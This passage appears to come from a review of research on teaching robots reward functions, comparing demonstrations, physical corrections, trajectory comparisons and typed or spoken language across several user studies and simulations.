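| Fitzgerald and colleagues | The best of a batch of random trajectories | The teacher makes no deliberate errors | Not tested |

A good route is still recognizable when the recording is noisy, but a demonstrator who makes bad choices may end up somewhere else.

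The evidence on corrections is thinner. In the ten environments, a correction replaces a whole segment with an expert's attempt, so it resembles a demonstration more than a push. In *INQUIRE*, a correction is a small improvement, but the learner treats it as an ordinary comparison. Most physical corrections are pushes that last a second and that the robot has to extend along its path, and neither study models these.

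Language performs best in the ten environments but worse than comparisons in the simulated house. The "language" in the ten environments is numbers computed from the true reward, while in the house it is sentences that a program has to turn into numbers. None of these studies tests ordinary sentences, demonstrations and physical corrections on the same task.

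## How do the channels compare when people teach robots?

No study seems to have had people teach one robot the same task with ordinary sentences, demonstrations and physical corrections in turn. Most studies with human teachers compare two channels, one of which is usually a choice between trajectories. Nearly all of these studies have between 8 and 15 participants, so only large differences are detectable.

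### Demonstrations against corrections and comparisons

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* comes closest to directly testing corrections against demonstrations, but its teachers were simulated. Fifteen of them each gave a robot arm six inputs to teach it to carry coffee close to the table or keep it away from a laptop. Corrections alone led to lower regret than demonstrations alone or comparisons alone. The researchers' explanation is that someone who corrects the robot sees what it has learned after each input, whereas a demonstrator gives all six inputs before the robot learns anything. But a simpler method that copies the demonstrator's actions did about as well from six demonstrations as the reward learner did from six corrections. So corrections may have done better partly because the reward learner was poor at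 learning from demonstrations.

The same researchers then had 15 people from their campus teach a real robot arm. Each person taught one task, such as keeping a cup near the table or scooping and pouring, to four different learning programs. Nobody taught by corrections alone, so this study can't confirm the simulated result. Two of the programs did let participants choose between correcting part of the robot's movement and demonstrating again, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they kept demonstrating. Pushing the arm is much less useful when it is nowhere near the table than when it is carrying the coffee over the laptop.

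Participants also gave one program two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. They didn't find this mixture significantly easier to give than six demonstrations.

Comparisons did much better relative to demonstrations when people had to control the robot from a keyboard. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes a study in which a Fetch robot's arm had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One version of the robot learned only from demonstrations. The other learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons, according to the original report, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). The researchers chose the number of inputs so that a simulated teacher would convey the reward about equally well to both versions. If one version does worse with people, the likely reason is something the simulated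 teacher doesn't do, such as fumbling with the keys.

Users rated the demonstration-only robot significantly lower at the task, and in many cases it didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one test scene the obstacle stood closer to the robot than it had during teaching, so under the learned reward, avoiding it outweighed reaching the goal. Several users complained about the joystick controls ("I had a hard time controlling the robot"), but the researchers suspect that poorly designed features and too little variety in the teaching scenes also contributed.

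Users nevertheless did not rate the version with comparisons as easier to use (p = 0.30). The program needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, so users waited about 11 minutes for 15 questions. The questions could also be hard to answer. In another study, 12 people answered questions about the Fetch robot and 15 answered questions about two simulated tasks. They found comparisons significantly easier when the program picked the pair with the highest expected information than when it picked the pair that would rule out the most rewards. The second method sometimes picked two trajectories that people couldn't tell apart.

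### Typed remarks against comparisons

Only one of these studies has people teach a real robot both with sentences and through another channel, then judge what it learned from each. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), ten people taught a small robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on the stove. With one method, they watched one trajectory and typed how it should change, for example by moving farther from the stove. With the other, they watched two trajectories and picked the better one. Each person did 20 rounds with each method, and half started with the typed feedback.

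The learner makes two assumptions when it receives a remark. The first is that the person would prefer a trajectory that differs from the one shown in the way the remark describes. The second is that this change would please the person more than the changes other remarks would have produced. The second assumption applies the choice model's idea that a speaker chooses one sentence over others, and it made learning faster in simulation.

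Every five rounds, participants rated the best trajectory according to what the robot had learned so far. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with remarks. The survey answers were more mixed:

| Participants who called the method | Typed remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

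People took only 11.3% less time to give a remark than to make a comparison, even though they watched one trajectory for a remark and two for a comparison. Typing must have used up much of the time they saved. Speaking would presumably have been faster.

Two features of the study favour remarks. The program picked the trajectories at random, which wastes many comparisons, while a person can find something to say about almost any trajectory. The researchers had also trained the language model on sentences paired with trajectories from the same task, covering the pan, the spoon and the speed, so an owner who cared about something else would have had less success.

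The ratings are also a somewhat unreliable measure. With remarks, average ratings fell between the fifth and tenth rounds, even though the robot had more evidence by then. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, or to people being more lenient when they have watched the robot only a few times. If leniency is the reason, remarks have an unfair advantage throughout, because people who use them watch half as many trajectories.

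### How much effort does each channel take?

The one large study measures only effort. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested 144 people online, half with Lunar Lander and half with captions for photographs. The Lunar Lander participants flew the craft themselves, gave a video of a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and marked the best part of a video with a slider. They did each task five times.

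Marking the best part was the least popular by a wide margin. It took the longest, and people rated it the most tiring and frustrating. Flying the craft and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were quicker than comparing two videos and left people more confident in their answers. Participants ranked flying first overall and comparisons second. For captions, writing one's own came third, behind judging a caption and choosing between two.

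Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers. There are far more ways to fly a lander than to answer a yes-or-no question, yet flying was among the easiest ways to teach. They suggest that people don't consider every possible flight. That is plausible, but it conflicts with the usual model of demonstrations in reward learning, which assumes that the person chose from everything they could have shown.

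The result may not apply to robots. Lunar Lander has four controls, and none of the reported measures depended on whether the craft landed safely, so a demonstration that ended in an early crash still counted as quick. Flying also took more attention than people realised. They reacted more slowly to a circle changing colour on the screen while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

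The study could also be misread as a test of corrections. Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same category as marking the best part of a video, since both involve picking out a stretch of behaviour, but they tested only the marking. Marking required people to search through a recording with a slider, which they don't have to do when they push a robot's arm aside as it heads for a laptop.

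Demonstrating a task on a real robot arm is demanding mainly because it takes physical effort. With physical demand excluded, the workload ratings that Merker and colleagues compared average 22.7 for demonstrations and 20.1 for comparisons, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.66).

The way a person demonstrates a task can matter more than the choice to use demonstrations. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people spent equal time with each of three ways of controlling a robot arm and hand. Guiding the arm directly produced 481 successful demonstrations, while the two remote-control systems produced 151 and 28. With the worst system, nobody successfully demonstrated wiping a whiteboard or typing on a keyboard, because they couldn't judge depth or the robot responded too late. The result of comparing spoken instructions with demonstrations could therefore depend heavily on which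 interface the researcher chose.

Guiding a robot by hand isn't always the best choice, though. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a joystick and with hand gestures in a study of eight people. Guiding by hand gave the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload, and it was the most successful for tasks that involved contact or careful orientation. The joystick did best for picking up a peg. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), people practised until they felt ready, and they needed less practice to guide an arm by hand than to control it through virtual reality or a 3D mouse. Half of the participants called themselves experts in training robots, so they may not be typical of people in most households.

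### What would a fair price be?

None of these studies keeps people's time or effort equal across channels. *DexDirect* equalises time, but only between ways of demonstrating.

| Study | What people used | What the researchers kept equal |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* | Demonstrations, or one demonstration and 15 comparisons | Accuracy with a simulated teacher |
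| *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* | Demonstrations, or various mixtures | Number of inputs |
| *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* | Typed remarks or comparisons | Number of inputs |
| Koppol and colleagues | Demonstrations, ratings, comparisons or marking | Number of inputs |
| *DexDirect* | Three ways of demonstrating | Time |

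Counting inputs is unfair to language if a sentence takes seconds and a demonstration takes minutes. Suppose an owner needs two minutes to guide the arm through the coffee task and put everything back, and ten seconds to say a sentence. The owner could then say 12 sentences in the time of one demonstration, but may run out of useful things to say after three or four. If the sentence is a correction, the owner also has to watch the robot make the mistake first. If that takes 30 seconds, each correction takes 40 seconds in total, and the owner can give only three in the time of one demonstration.

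When Schiavi and colleagues used directions such as "more to the left" to help a simulated walking robot learn to navigate, they needed 350 to 500 of them, compared with 50 to 100 demonstrated actions. Giving a direction would therefore have to take roughly a tenth to a third as long as demonstrating an action for the total teaching time to be the same. In a simulated, simplified game of billiards, directions worked at least as well as demonstrations, so whichever took less time to give would be the better choice.

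Experiments also underestimate the effort of using language, because the participants are told what to want. An owner at home would first have to work out what bothers them about the robot's behaviour, and no study of robots has timed that step. Participants are also mostly young and from universities (their average age in the comparison study by Merker and colleagues was 24), so they probably type faster than many owners and may find a robot arm easier to push around.

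### Words for features, demonstrations for trade-offs?

The channels may complement each other rather than compete, because they convey different things. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that language is better for specifying which features matter, and demonstrations are better for showing how much each one matters.

These are two separate claims. Testing them would mean comparing four combinations, with people specifying the features by language or demonstration and the weights by language or demonstration. The experiments include only one combination, because every method uses language to choose the features and demonstrations to set the weights. The methods differ only in how they edit the list of features.

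In the user study, 12 people from a university each taught three versions of the system by typing corrections to a simulated arm, five per version, with the ideal movement displayed. They gave no demonstrations. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that an expert had recorded on a real arm, and the robot learned the assigned reward well. Participants thought the full system understood their intentions better than either of the other two versions. This is decent evidence that the method for editing features works, but the study didn't test whether the same people could have shown the features by moving the arm, or stated the weights in words.

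The simulations do support a weaker version of the first claim. In seven scenarios on a small grid, every method learned weights from expert demonstrations, but normalized reward ranged from 0.43 to 1.00, depending on how well the method had edited the features. Good demonstrations evidently couldn't make up for a bad list of features. The list could still have come from a source other than language, such as the feature traces people give by guiding the arm away from an object.

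Typed corrections also share a weakness with pushes, because people respond to what they see. In one scenario, a phone lies on top of a laptop. The robot avoids the laptop and so happens to avoid the phone too. The example correction is "Good, don't spill on my laptop," which doesn't mention the phone. The robot learns that it has ignored the phone only when somebody removes the laptop.

A better test of the first claim comes from a study in which the robot does the talking. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the fact that people can't attend to everything while they guide an arm. In their model, each feature has its own rationality parameter, and the probability of a demonstration depends on

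exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

For each feature, the demonstrations depend only on the product of β and w. An owner who cares a lot about the laptop (w = −3) but pays little attention to it (β = 0.1) produces the same demonstrations as one who hardly cares (w = −0.3) but pays full attention (β = 1). So if the distance to the laptop varies a lot from one demonstration to the next, the robot can't tell whether the owner doesn't care about the laptop or isn't paying attention to it.

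The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, and leaves out those that a language model labels irrelevant to the task. Then it says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people's new demonstrations were more informative after they heard such a sentence than when they had no guidance or had only watched the robot. People conveyed the weights through demonstrations in every case, and only the words about the features differed. This suggests that words are good at singling out a feature, at least when the person hears them and doesn't have to come up with them.

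The later study by Merker and colleagues used the same kind of sentence before comparisons, with 12 people and ten comparisons per task. Naming the unclear feature significantly improved the reward the robot recovered and lowered the workload. But if the person looks only at the distance to the laptop, their answers contain no information about how to balance it against the other features. In simulations where just one feature was unclear, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest.

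This fits the proposed division of labour, except that here comparisons conveyed the trade-off, so demonstrations are not the only way to do it. Language may not need much help with weights either. In the study with the spoon and the pan, the robot learned from typed remarks alone. A single "farther from the pan" doesn't specify how much farther. But if someone says it when the spoon passes 5 cm from the pan, and says "faster" when the spoon takes a long way round at 20 cm, the robot can roughly infer how that person weighs distance against speed. A series of vague remarks about particular movements can therefore convey some of the information a demonstration would.

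People don't keep to the division when left to themselves. *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023) recorded what people said while guiding a robot arm. Many remarks were about goals and the order of steps, which are hard to infer from a movement. Others were about how to move, such as "Lower the object very carefully", which is closer to a weight than to a feature. The learner can use these remarks to judge which parts of the demonstration matter.

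### Robots that already follow instructions

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models usually have no explicit reward function, so after a correction changes what the robot does, there are no reward weights to check. Language presumably works well with them, since they already take sentences as input.

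Giving robots written advice has had disappointing results so far. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a program watched failed attempts at four simulated tasks and wrote advice on how to do better. The researchers checked 50 pieces of advice by hand, without knowing which robot model had failed. The advice identified the cause of the failure in 44 cases, and the robot could in principle have carried out all 50. Yet the robots made poor use of the advice, succeeding less often when they tried again with it than when they tried again without it. The shortfall was no smaller for failures that began at the very first step, which suggests that the problem was not that the advice came too early.

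Tests of corrections need a baseline in which the robot tries again without advice. A robot that succeeds half the time by luck will succeed on about half of its failed attempts if it repeats them, even without a correction. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) tests one-sentence corrections but repeats only the failed attempts in simulation and lacks this baseline, which it lists as a limitation. The researchers also wrote the corrections themselves, and they presumably know better than an owner what such a robot responds to.

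*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) has a more useful design for measuring human effort, although its robot builds a new policy from each instruction. Participants get the robot to place a cup upright on a table, and then a box upright on a shelf. When the robot fails, they type a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top", which it saves as a skill. The researchers switch the corrections and saved skills on and off across six conditions to measure whether correcting the robot on the cup saves effort with the box. However, they compare corrections with no human help, not with demonstrations.

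People still usually correct these robots by physically intervening. *OopsieRecover* (2026) points out that existing methods treat an intervention as a few more examples of what to do in that situation, so they need many interventions in similar situations before the robot generalises. In its method, the person takes over and adds a short comment. A second model proposes explanations for what the person did, tests them, and uses the result to choose among the robot's possible movements, without retraining the robot. If the owner pulls the cup away from the laptop and mentions the laptop, the robot can look for a reason that would also apply to the next laptop. Running the method without the comments, and again without the interventions, would be an easy way to measure how much each contributes.
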